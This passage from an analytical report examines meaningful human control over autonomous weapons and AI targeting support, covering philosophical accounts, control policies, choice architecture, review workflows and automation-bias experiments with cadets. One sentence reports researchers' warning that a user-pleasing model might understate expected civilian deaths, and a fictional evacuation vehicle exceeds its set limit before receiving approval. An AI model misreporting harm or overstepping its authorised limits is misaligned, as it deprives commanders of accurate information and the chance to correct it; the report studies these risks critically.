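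They assume that a practical definition must not condemn weapons that armed forces now use without controversy, so the components describe present practice more than they test it. They also don't specify who must exercise control. It could be the commander who sets the rules of engagement, the officer who orders one attack or the engineer who designs the weapon. Most people could agree on what counts as "enough information" for a crew firing a missile at a warship, but it is much less clear what an officer needs to know about a score that software has given to a truck.

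### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, base their philosophical account of control on a theory of responsibility from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on free will. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a good reason to go outside and help a stranger, yet be unable to do it, because the phobia does not respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon, its software and its operators as one such mechanism, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

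Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. For the facts, they use a pair of conditionals from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be "there are children at the target". Then the system tracks P if both of these hold:

- If P were true, the system would indicate that children are present.
- If P were false, it would not indicate this.

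The word "would" excludes systems that are right by luck. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies, apparently without error, but most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, because it was tracking the snow. The human reasons must also determine what the system does. If a commander would call off an attack on learning that children had arrived, the system must ensure that this change of mind stops the attack.

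Tracing means that one can follow what the system does back to at least one person who properly understands the system and the moral significance of using it. That person may have acted much earlier. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash but is responsible for deciding to drink before driving.

Neither condition requires a human in the loop. The relevant reasons can be those of designers or legislators, so a system may be under control even when it does not follow its operator's wishes. A system can also be under control and serve a wicked purpose, because the conditions do not test whether the purpose is good.

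### A gun that passes and a button press that fails

A ship's anti-missile gun in automatic mode on the open sea satisfies both tracking and tracing, even though nobody approves the individual shots. The officers want to stop only objects that are flying at the ship to destroy it. Far from other air traffic, speed and course distinguish missiles well. The gun would not fire at an airliner passing high overhead, and an officer would switch it off before a friendly aircraft was due. The gun and its crew together therefore track the right reasons. Tracing also succeeds because the officer who turned the gun on has trained on it and knows what it will shoot at. In a harbour beside a busy airport, tracking could fail with the same gun and crew.

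Suppose that in the missile launcher search described earlier, most launchers in the training images stood on bare ground, and the model learned to label any long vehicle on bare ground as a launcher. It flags a bus parked on a dirt lot. The officer sees a marker, a score of 0.93 and a button, and has 20 seconds to decide. The officer presses the button, and a drone destroys the bus.

Tracking fails because the officer would have refused to attack a bus, but the marker and the score would have looked the same for a bus as for a launcher. Tracing also fails if nobody explained the score to the officer, the engineers never learned where the armed forces would use the model, and the commander who set the threshold had seen only test results. In that case, none of them understood what the system would do in that place. If the commander had known about the bare ground and ordered the search anyway,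 one could trace the attack to the commander, but the system would still not track the right facts.

In the usual terms, a human is in the loop for the bus and only on the loop for the gun. Those terms alone would suggest that the human has more control in the bus case, when the human actually has more in the gun case.

### Control that varies with weapon and setting

A single rule for all weapons looks unpromising if the same gun can be under adequate human control at sea but not beside an airport. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, reach that conclusion by asking what the human is there to do. They identify three jobs: to keep a malfunction from harming civilians, to ensure that someone can be held legally responsible, and to ensure that a moral being makes the decisions about people's lives.

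Amoroso and Tamburrini then examine three uniform policies. A ban on all machine targeting would do the three jobs, but it would also rule out defences against incoming missiles, which few people object to. A human veto over every weapon would encourage the development of ever faster weapons that their supervisors could do little to influence. Limits set before launch cannot account for civilians who arrive later. They therefore propose a strict default, and states would have to agree on every exception to it.

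| Weapon and setting | Control that might be enough |
| --- | --- |
| Any weapon or use without an agreed exception | A person chooses each target, at most with a program suggesting alternatives |
| Purely defensive weapons against objects, such as Iron Dome | The weapon selects and attacks; a person supervises and can abort |
| Systems that shield vehicles from rockets, such as Trophy | The same, but not where many civilians are present |
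| Planned targets, or highly predictable settings such as the high seas, when radio links are poor | The weapon selects; a person approves each attack |
| Weapons that nobody supervises after launch | None, unless area and time are so narrow that targeting decisions reliably trace back to people |

The default places the burden of reaching agreement on states that want more autonomy. This is cautious, but it gives those states a reason to reject the whole scheme. The default is also less strict on decision support systems than on weapons. If the program had shown the bus in a list of 20 vehicles and the officer had picked it, the attack would have complied, because a person would have chosen the target from a program's suggestions.

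### Judgement at the attack or limits set beforehand

The main dispute is over the last row of the table. In *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), Human Rights Watch demands control over individual attacks, "not simply overall operations". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell for the stricter view that an operator must always take a "near-time decision" to start each attack.

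In support of its position, Article 36 argues that the law of war places its obligations on people, and requires those who plan or decide on an attack to judge a specific military objective in the circumstances at the time. A machine that goes from one objective to the next without a new human judgement skips that step, however accurate it is. The group also fears that autonomy will stretch the meaning of "an attack". If a week of strikes across a province counted as one attack, a commander could approve the whole operation because its expected results were acceptable, even if many of the strikes would be unlawful on their own.

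Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* sets out the opposing view, that developers, commanders and operators all exercise control during a weapon's life. Developers, for example, design the operator's screen, and commanders test the weapon with their units before using it. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) cites a model that divides military decision-making even more finely, into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the attack itself.

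The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) takes this furthest, arguing that people can control even a weapon they can neither guide nor stop after launch. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a heavy farm vehicle. A competent commander who knows this would keep it away from building sites and send it over farmland only at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks may still be about. The commander could also require several sensors to agree before the weapon attacks, or load a list of markings it must not strike. Each limit narrows the range of possible outcomes. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He holds that control requires people only in the policy loop.

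Wood also rejects the tracking condition, at least as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply it. By his account, they conclude that autonomous weapons fail it because such weapons cannot follow the reasoning that the law requires. He compares such weapons to a thermostat that keeps an office at the chosen temperature but cannot detect that a visitor has an illness that makes cold rooms dangerous. If the owner forgets to raise the temperature, Wood argues, the owner has been careless, but the thermostat was still under control. This is persuasive if the system is only the thermostat, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include the people in the system. If the visitor calls at noon and the owner can adjust the thermostat then, the owner and thermostat together form a system that responds to the news. They do not if the owner can set the thermostat only in the early morning, and someone who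 has launched a weapon that nobody can recall is in the same position.

Wood's standard can also seem too easy to meet. He says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun but is using it with gross negligence. If so, a weapon can be under meaningful human control and still endanger everyone nearby, and other rules must protect civilians. Wood accepts much of this. He treats control as a minimum, assumes that users act in good faith, and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

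Wood is more critical of decision support systems. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon has to think through the targets, bystanders and limits beforehand, so the weapon can extend that person's will. An analyst who receives a recommendation first and then defers to it has handed the judgement to the system, even though the analyst formally makes every choice. Wood calls such systems "will-offloading". He does not think every decision support system has this effect, and design and training can reduce it.

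### When foresight fails

Limits set beforehand work only as long as the setting stays roughly as the commander expected. Article 36 argues that, in settings of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer time necessarily mean less control. A simple model shows how fast this can happen. Suppose that civilian vehicles which the weapon would mistake for tanks turn up at random, at a rate of *r* per square kilometre per hour. The chance that at least one enters an area of *A* square kilometres within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*rAt*). With an invented rate of 0.005, the results are:

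| Area | Time | Chance that at least one such vehicle arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 km² | 30 minutes | 5% |
| 20 km² | 6 hours | 45% |
| 80 km² | 6 hours | 91% |

The commander may have made an equally careful judgement in all three cases. Real settings can be worse than the model because refugees travel in groups and enemies try to surprise their opponents. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the example of the Harpy NG, which can patrol an area for several hours. The conditions that justified its launch may no longer hold if civilians enter the area or the enemy changes its behaviour. The commander's aims may also change, for instance because of a ceasefire.

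Wood answers that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, and that users should take more precautions as the distance and delay grow. This is reasonable, but Wood thereby concedes that the size of the area and the length of the mission matter. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept unsupervised weapons within a narrow enough area and time. Both sides could therefore accept a weapon that searches for and attacks tanks for ten minutes in an empty valley, but they disagree about one that patrols an inhabited area for an afternoon.

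### The weakness of a late override

Just Security argues that relying on an operator to stop the weapon when something unexpected happens is a weak safeguard, because operators in some ways have the least control of anyone involved. They tire during long watches, they tend to trust the machine, and the weapon may act too fast for them to intervene. A screen that hides the software's uncertainty reduces their control further. Just Security therefore says armed forces should deal with foreseeable problems during design and planning, when people have time to think and can still change the weapon or cancel its use.

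But a late override can use newer information than any earlier decision. Van Diggelen and colleagues explain that real-time control can use all the current information, provided that it reaches the operator, but may leave less time for moral thought than prior control, and sometimes too little. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and keeping real-time control for last-minute changes. On this view, an unreliable override is still worth having, but armed forces should not use it to justify a larger area or a longer mission than they would otherwise allow.

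### Meaningful human command

*Meaningful Human Command*, an April 2026 paper by Adam Hepworth and three colleagues in Australia, argues against requiring constant human supervision. It says that an enemy can jam the radio links supervision depends on, and that waiting for a human loses the speed armed forces want from autonomy. The paper proposes that commanders rely on mission orders instead, and that the machine act only within limits engineers have tested and certified.

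They illustrate this with a fictional unmanned vehicle that evacuates a wounded soldier. The commander chooses one of three routes, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle requests guidance, but its message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway because the commander's overall aim is to save the soldier. The commander learns of this partway through and approves.

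The story shows why a rigid limit can defeat its own purpose, and a good human driver would probably have done the same as the vehicle. But the vehicle exceeded its limit first and received approval afterwards. A commander can still approve or correct a detour at that point, but judging an attack after it has happened changes nothing for the people it hit. The story is also fiction, so it cannot show how often a machine would interpret a commander's purpose correctly. For weapons, the proposal would need a rule that a machine that loses contact may do less than its orders allow but never more.

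### Who answers when control is spread out

Spreading control over many people can also create responsibility gaps, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. In the bus example, the engineers can say that they never chose the area, the commander can say that the model had passed its tests, and the officer can say that there were only 20 seconds. If each acted reasonably on what they knew, it is hard to blame any of them, even though together they killed the passengers. Ethicists call this difficulty the problem of many hands.

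Hepworth and colleagues deny that there is a responsibility gap, arguing that people make decisions at every point up to a weapon's deployment, so a chain of responsibility always exists. Horowitz and Scharre similarly hold that each person answers for their own part. This view works when one part was clearly faulty, for example when a tester falsified a result. It works less well when the harm comes from how the parts combine, because people can make every decision in the chain without any of them knowing enough to be responsible for the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A government that simply declares someone responsible may therefore treat that person unfairly and may also lose in court.

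The person nearest the attack is the easiest to blame. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that a human can become a scapegoat for faults in a system's design. They compare this with a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in a difficult situation. The driver has formal control but too little time and information to use it.

Two requirements would make a gap less likely without leaving every decision to the moment of attack. Article 36 accepts that information may come from many people and machines, but insists that knowledge of the aim, the technology and the setting must come together at some point so that someone can make an informed judgement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make such checks feasible. In the launcher search, the commander could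 have asked to see the vehicles that the model wrongly flagged in a trial over similar ground. Seeing buses on dirt lots would have revealed the fault before anyone had to find it in 20 seconds.

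## How can software shape a choice that a person still makes?

In those 20 seconds, the officer could have refused to attack the bus. But other people and the software had already determined what the officer could see, which facts appeared beside it and how long the officer had to think. Behavioural scientists call this choice architecture, the way a designer or program selects, orders and presents options.

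Most research on choice architecture concerns shoppers and website users, but some of it also applies to military software. *Harmful Online Choice Architecture* (2024), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, says that every digital interface that lets people choose has a choice architecture. This includes a targeting screen, since some target has to come first on the list. Competition Policy International's *TechREG Chronicle* (2022) lists default settings, notifications and recommender systems among the features that affect choices, and notes that research has often examined only their benefits or only their harms.

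### Choice architecture and cognitive autonomy

The Stanford FSI essay *Who Holds the Reins?* applies the idea to war. It distinguishes agency, or control over one's actions, from cognitive autonomy, the ability to determine when a choice "needs to be maintained or altered", given a thorough understanding of the context, the influences on the choice and the result one wants. An officer who can approve or refuse every strike has agency, but the author argues that the officer cannot claim the decision as their own if a program did the reasoning.

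Choice architecture, which includes the number and variety of options a system shows people, can steer them towards choices they might not have made independently, often without their noticing. The author goes too far in concluding that losing control over choice architecture means losing control over reasoning. Commanders have always picked from plans that their staff drew up, and they can reason perfectly well about those plans, though it is much harder to reason about a plan that nobody showed them. The definition of cognitive autonomy suggests a more modest test, which is whether an officer could tell that a proposed target was the wrong one. The author treats cognitive autonomy as a matter of degree and leaves open how much of it people should keep.

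### Which data the system has

A program can only find targets in the data it receives. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that sensor availability and enemy deception can skew those data. Suppose launchers are equally common in both halves of a town, but drones spend 80 per cent of their flying hours over the eastern half because air defences protect the west. If the software finds launchers at the same rate per flying hour everywhere, 80 per cent of the launchers it marks will be in the east. An officer who sees the cluster may send even more drones there, and they will find more launchers.

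Some information never reaches the program for bureaucratic reasons. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) examined how software could help the US military supply ammunition and plan air missions. It found that much of the necessary data existed only in individual units, often in PowerPoint slides or spreadsheets each unit had designed for itself. The program could lack information about civilians for the same reason. If a liaison officer keeps the list of emergency shelters in a spreadsheet that the program cannot read, a school that took in refugees yesterday may appear on the targeting screen as an empty building.

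Data also contain assumptions about how people behave. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Greipl, a legal researcher in Geneva, gives the example of software that looks for threats by analysing how people walk. If the training data include few disabled people, the software may flag a civilian who has an unusual gait or uses a walking aid. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* lists people who carry weapons legitimately, such as police officers, as another group that could be wrongly flagged. Greipl expects such errors to go unnoticed when they match what the decision-maker already believes. For example, an officer who thinks everyone left in a district is hostile will probably not question a flag on a man with a limp.

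### Which cases it flags, and above what score

Analysts may overlook what the software does not flag, including anything it was not built to detect. A program that marks only military vehicles in video of a market square will put a bright box around a military truck but not around the 60 people queuing for bread beside it.

Flags can also mislead as a group even when each one is correct. In the 2026 policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that training may accidentally reward a system for preferring targets that are easy to confirm over targets that matter. Such a system might list parked trucks and leave out a well-hidden command post, and an officer who checked every truck would not discover the omission.

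The threshold determines how many doubtful cases reach the officer. CSET recommends that forces prepare to adjust software settings as conditions and their risk tolerance change. This is sensible, but whoever reviews the flags needs to know about each adjustment. In the launcher search from the first section, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 cut the share of correct flags from 41 to 15 per cent. If a staff officer lowers the threshold on Tuesday because headquarters wants more targets, and the screen still shows the same red marker, a reviewer on Wednesday has no reason to trust the marker less than on Monday.

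A reviewer may learn from experience when a system tends to be wrong, but a software update can make that knowledge out of date. Klaudia Klonowska, who wrote a doctoral thesis on these systems, says in the University of Amsterdam's *AI's mistakes in warfare* (2026) that engineers work alongside commanders and constantly change the interface, data and models. They usually cannot test the updated system adequately, and a small change in the code can have large consequences.

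### Ranking, wording and defaults

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an imagined operation in which analysts ask a system to find targets. The system combines intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts from civilians nearby. It gives the analysts a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each. One analyst picks a target and asks how to strike it, and the system suggests combinations of aircraft and munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only what is already in the area. The available munition has a larger blast radius, so the system revises its estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer then weigh the extra harm against the risk that the target will escape.

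Nobody in this example hides anything from the commander, and a good system should display the warning about the blast radius. But the commander must still choose between a more dangerous strike and a lost target. The staff could perhaps have followed the vehicle until it reached an empty road, but a program that only generates combinations of aircraft and munitions will not list waiting as an option. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that these systems structure the decision before a human enters it, though in this case the analyst's request also narrowed the options.

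Ranking targets can have much the same effect as the top-20 list in the launcher search, even if the program shows every target. An officer who has time to examine only five of 50 targets will probably never examine the 45 ranked lowest.

The wording of a recommendation can hide how much it claims. The ICRC contrasts a plain description, that a vehicle is an armoured fighting vehicle, with a message that predicts with 85 per cent confidence that it is a threatening enemy tank and recommends long-range artillery. The second message claims that the vehicle is a tank, that it belongs to the enemy and that it poses a threat, and it is unclear which of these claims the 85 per cent covers. If each had an 85 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three were true would be 0.85³, or about 61 per cent. Neither figure shows that artillery is the best response. Telling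 the officer that there was a 39 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target would convey the same information as the 61 per cent figure, but would probably get a different reaction.

Language models make wording more important because they write fluent reasons for whatever they propose. CSET warns that they can present false information confidently, invent justifications and make users more likely to accept wrong recommendations, an effect that researchers have measured in other settings. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that a model that has learned to please its users might play down expected civilian deaths when an accurate figure would get in the way of the mission. They say researchers have observed this type of failure in experiments with advanced models, and they consider it plausible in military use.

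A default is what happens if nobody intervenes. Suppose a commander approves a strike on a building on Monday, and families move into it on Wednesday. If approved targets stay on the list until someone removes them, aircraft may bomb the building on Thursday because nobody checked again. If approvals expire after 24 hours, someone has to renew this one and may notice the families. The commander has the same authority under both defaults. Software can also automate steps that follow the approval. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that decision support systems can draft orders and send them to units automatically. This saves time and prevents typing errors, but it also means fewer people read the order before someone carries it out.

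### How fast the items arrive

With the Maven Smart System, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had required 2,000 in Iraq in 2003, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. They also quote Admiral Cooper, who said AI tools can cut processes that took hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. Holland Michel cites slightly more cautious estimates, in which hours of searching and analysis shrink to minutes, and minutes to seconds.

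Software that speeds up analysis can give an officer more or less time to check each target, depending on how commanders use the time it saves. If software finds a launcher in one minute instead of an hour, the officer could spend the other 59 minutes checking it. An officer who receives six proposed targets an hour has ten minutes for each. If headquarters uses the faster software to send 180 an hour, the officer has 20 seconds for each, even though the rule that a human must approve every target hasn't changed. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, worries that judgement becomes a procedure when armed forces measure success by the speed and number of their strikes.

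Slowing down also has a military justification. The ICRC supports "tactical patience", which means waiting for a clearer picture when the situation allows, and cites a US Army handout on preventing civilian casualties. Waiting is feasible for many targets on a planned list, because they will still be there in an hour, but it does not help a ship's crew facing an incoming missile.

### When the reviewer sees only what the machine saw

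The Stanford essay's most important claim is that human oversight of a machine may be illusory when people rely on the same inputs as the machine, because they then depend on it to acquire and present what they need to know. According to the essay, meaningful oversight is plausible if people have independent inputs.

The claim is right about many errors but not all of them. A wooden decoy that looks real on video can fool both the software and a person watching the same video. But people and image classifiers make different mistakes, so the person may see at once that a supposed launcher is a bus. It therefore helps to distinguish a reviewer who sees the original data from one who sees only the machine's extract, such as a marker, a score and a line of text.

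| What the reviewer has | A bus that the software took for a launcher | A decoy that looks real on video | A real launcher beside a clinic missing from the map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marker, score and a line of text | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The full video | Probably noticed | Missed | Noticed only if the clinic is recognisable |
| The video and a recent report from someone nearby | Probably noticed | Perhaps noticed | Probably noticed |

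Operators cannot check some outputs against original data. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College study, Pfaff (2026) points out that operators can compare a label such as "tank" with the sensor image, but cannot know beforehand whether a plan will work. Predictions of the enemy's intentions are similarly hard to check. Pfaff says people then trust such outputs almost entirely according to how well the outputs fit their experience, which can reinforce existing biases. Even the outcome may not show whether a plan was sound, because a failed plan may still have been the best one available, and a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation.

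Combining several tasks in one program can remove independent checks without anyone deciding to. In a traditional staff, one analyst might identify a vehicle, another estimate the damage and a third choose the weapon, and any of them could raise a doubt. Holland Michel warns that if one system merges these steps into a single output, the human may be left only to approve or reject a finished plan. An error in the first step then affects all the later ones. The number of sources on the screen can also mislead. An intercepted call, a summary of the call and a watch-list entry based on the summary may look like three sources, but all three are wrong if the translator misheard the call.

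The same problem can continue after the attack. Annett and Giordano warn that if the data systems that informed a decision also measure its effects, commanders infer the outcome instead of observing it. Suppose software mistakes a family's car for an enemy vehicle and an aircraft destroys it. The software may then record one enemy vehicle destroyed. If engineers use that record as training data, the error will make the next version more likely to label similar cars as enemy vehicles.

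The ICRC recommends that designers let users compare a system's output with another source. It also thinks an officer is unlikely to meet the legal duty to assess the available information if they rely solely on one system's output to judge whether something is a lawful target. The second source must be independent of the first, and an officer can check this only by knowing where each piece of information came from.

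### A hypothetical example with numbers

In an invented example, an area has 100,000 inhabitants, of whom 1,000 are fighters. Software scores everyone and correctly flags 90 per cent of the fighters. The table compares two versions of the software, one that wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 99,000 people and one that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent.

| | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 0.1% |
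| --- | --- | --- |
| Fighters flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Other people flagged | 990 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 48% | 90% |
| Fighters never flagged | 100 | 100 |

Both versions find the same number of fighters, so the second is better software and not merely the first with a higher threshold.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 flagged cases are wrong, which is close to the second column. A reviewer with independent information, such as recent reports from people who know the area, catches 60 of the errors, while one who sees only the machine's extract catches 10. Both have formally reviewed every case. The second might even seem reliable, because someone who approves all 1,000 cases without reading them is right 90 per cent of the time.

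Adding another reviewer helps only if they have new information. If two people with independent information each catch 60 per cent of 100 errors, and their oversights are unrelated, 16 errors get past both. If the first reviewer sees an extract and misses about 90 of the errors, a second who sees the same extract and finds it convincing for the same reasons will approve the same 90 or so.

At 20 seconds a case, roughly the time that some reports from Gaza describe, one person can review the 1,000 cases in about 5.6 hours. At ten minutes a case, the review takes about 167 hours, or an eight-hour day for 21 people. That is a lot of staff time, but an army could provide it. The extra time is valuable if reviewers can use it to call up the original video, phone someone or wait for another drone, but it is of little use if all they have is a score and two lines of text.

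A careful review cannot make up for poor software either. The version with the higher false positive rate wrongly flags 990 people. If independent reviewers catch 60 per cent of these errors, 396 remain, which is four times the 99 the better version makes with no review.

Reviewing the flagged cases, however thoroughly, cannot find the 100 fighters whom the software never flagged. They are among the 99,001 people the better version left unflagged, about one in every 990. Someone could check a random sample of the unflagged, but 1,000 checks at ten minutes each would take 167 hours and find only about one fighter. Such a sample is mainly useful for estimating how many fighters the software misses.

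When software that marks places to protect misses one, it endangers civilians, whereas a missed fighter is a military problem. If a program marks 45 of a city's 50 clinics on the planners' map, checking those 45 will not reveal the other five, and the planners may assume that unmarked places contain nothing to protect.

### When a number stands in for a legal judgement

The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the direct military advantage.

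Suppose software gives a man a score of 0.93 because he telephones known fighters every day and often visits their buildings. He might be their commander, or he might deliver their meals. The score measures how closely his behaviour resembles that of people whom someone earlier labelled as fighters, but under the principle of distinction, whether he may be attacked depends on his role and what he is doing. A rule that staff may approve anyone above 0.9 substitutes the score for that legal judgment and sets in advance how much doubt is acceptable for everyone on the list. Greipl observes that users may overlook the difference between statistical and legal reasoning, and that a system can influence how people apply the law even if it never states anyone's legal status.

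Proportionality is harder still to reduce to a number. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) discusses the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths below which a commander may approve a strike without referring it to a higher level. The cut-off determines who decides, but officers may come to treat it as a test of whether a strike is lawful. Suppose the cut-off is ten and a program predicts eight deaths. The commander may approve the strike whether the target is a rocket depot or one junior fighter, although eight deaths could be proportionate for the depot and excessive for the fighter.

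Dorsey also expects a program's estimate to act as an anchor, a first figure that pulls later judgements towards it. Planners estimate the damage while comparing weapons, before the commander decides. If the estimate is eight deaths and a drone operator then reports that a full bus has stopped outside, the commander may raise the figure only to 15, even though a fresh calculation would give 40. Dorsey presents this as a risk and does not measure how often it happens to commanders.

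An estimate can be accurate about what it counts and still leave out much of the harm. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) explains that the law also requires attackers to consider indirect and delayed effects. A night strike on an electrical substation might kill nobody, so a model of blast damage would report zero deaths, but over the following week water pumps could stop and a hospital could run out of fuel for its generator. Some newer tools combine population density with the location of critical infrastructure, which could bring such effects to a planner's attention and so help people apply the law.

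According to the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023), Taylor Woodcock argues that algorithms are unfit to assess proportionality because someone has to weigh human lives against military gain, and that even generating a recommendation risks compromising the human decision. It seems reasonable to separate estimating the harm from judging whether it is excessive. How many people an attack would probably harm is partly an empirical question, and a commander who ignored a good estimate would be careless. Whether that harm is excessive is a judgement about values. A program that displays "proportionate" in green has answered both questions, and the officer then has to decide whether to disagree with it instead of thinking the matter through afresh.

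Klonowska's thesis, *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026), argues that retraining and adjusting models also shapes legal norms. For instance, engineers might add pick-up trucks to the category "military vehicle" because fighters often use them. The legal definition of a military objective would stay the same, but its practical meaning would change because many more farmers' trucks would appear on target lists.

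Armed forces turned such judgements into numbers long before machine learning. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (Dorsey, 2025) traces the habit back to the Vietnam War and notes that the Pentagon had dropped the casualty cut-off from its doctrine by 2018. But software can supply an estimate for every target on a long list, which gives officers many more occasions to rely on a number instead of their own judgement.

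### Human staffs also filter and frame

A commander without software also relies on information that other people have filtered. Junior officers choose which reports to pass on, summarise them and usually know which plan their superior prefers. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give two examples of what can go wrong despite large staffs and rigorous procedures: NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. A fair assessment of targeting software has to compare it with staffs like these, not with a perfectly informed commander.

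Software may also leave better evidence of how a decision was made. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US defence institute in Hawaii, argues that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, because memory, fear and time pressure affect them. A program can record which information it used and which options it rejected. An investigator could then discover that a safer option ranked twenty-first when the officer saw only the first 20. A tired staff officer might never have written that down. The record would not show whether the officer had understood the options on the screen.

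Software can also expand the options people choose from. The Royal Australian Air Force describes a coalition trial in which AI cut battle planning from minutes to seconds and gave planners more options, while humans remained in charge. More options help only if planners have time to compare them and the options really differ, since a suggestion to wait may be more useful than ten routes for the same bomber.

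Pfaff's study opens with an imagined case in which software leads soldiers to question a vehicle formation they might otherwise have dismissed. Sensors detect armoured vehicles in a valley, and at first the formation looks routine. A model flags it as odd because the vehicles are too spread out for defence and too irregular for an attack. The soldiers wonder whether the formation is a feint or is protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They adjust the model to search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either explanation, and continue to collect sensor data from the valley. Here too the software directs people's attention, but the soldiers form their own explanations and look for evidence that could distinguish between them. The officer in the bus example could not do this because the screen offered only a button.

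A human staff still differs from a program. A commander can ask a captain why a village is missing from the list, and the captain may admit to having forgotten it. A fault in a widely used model can appear on the same day in every headquarters that uses it, while one captain's blind spot affects only one headquarters. But engineers can look for a model's blind spots by running it on thousands of past cases, which they cannot do with a captain. An army could similarly test its reviewers by mixing known buses into their queue of suspected launchers and counting how many they approve as targets.

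## What do experiments show about how people use machine advice?

A simple way to test how people handle bad advice is to hide known buses in a reviewer's queue. Adding known launchers would also show how often the reviewer rejects good advice. Researchers have recently run similar tests on soldiers and cadets in the United States, Israel and Australia, though not every test had right and wrong answers.

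Researchers had reason to expect either too much reliance on machines or too little. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* is a University of Haifa plan to study whether military personnel would defer to AI because it seems objective, or prefer human analysts because of AI's limits and doubts about who would be accountable. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested two opposite predictions about American cadets. The pressure to act fast could make these future officers rely on software, or their training could make them more careful with it.

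Earlier studies gave more reason to worry about over-reliance. In 2024 Horowitz and Kahn published an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia. According to Kahn and colleagues, automation bias in that sample followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. In another 2024 study, by Holbrook and colleagues, participants made simulated decisions to kill. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, cites it as evidence that people trust machines too much in such decisions.

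### How often people accept wrong advice

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft identification task from the nine-country study to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a partly obscured image and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the first five of these, they could still work out the answer from what was visible. After answering, they usually saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, along with a reminder of their own answer, which they could then change. The researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was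 right, so about half were wrong.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent of the time. These figures understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they include rounds in which the advice was right. The paper counts 516 such rounds for cadets, close to the total expected if all rounds with AI advice are included: 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524. Roughly half of the 516, or 258, would have had wrong advice, and the cadets followed it in 20, which is nearly 8 per cent.

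A statistical model in the paper uses only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it. It estimates 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong recommendation | 20 | 143 |
| The same, as a share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
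| Adjusted share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to a correct recommendation | 229 | 718 |
| The same, as a share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted figures still don't measure how often people ended with the wrong answer. Because there were only two possible answers, wrong advice could only change the minds of people who were right at first. If a cadet mistook a hostile aircraft for a friendly one and the algorithm then made the same mistake, the cadet had no reason to switch, and the paper does not count this as automation bias.

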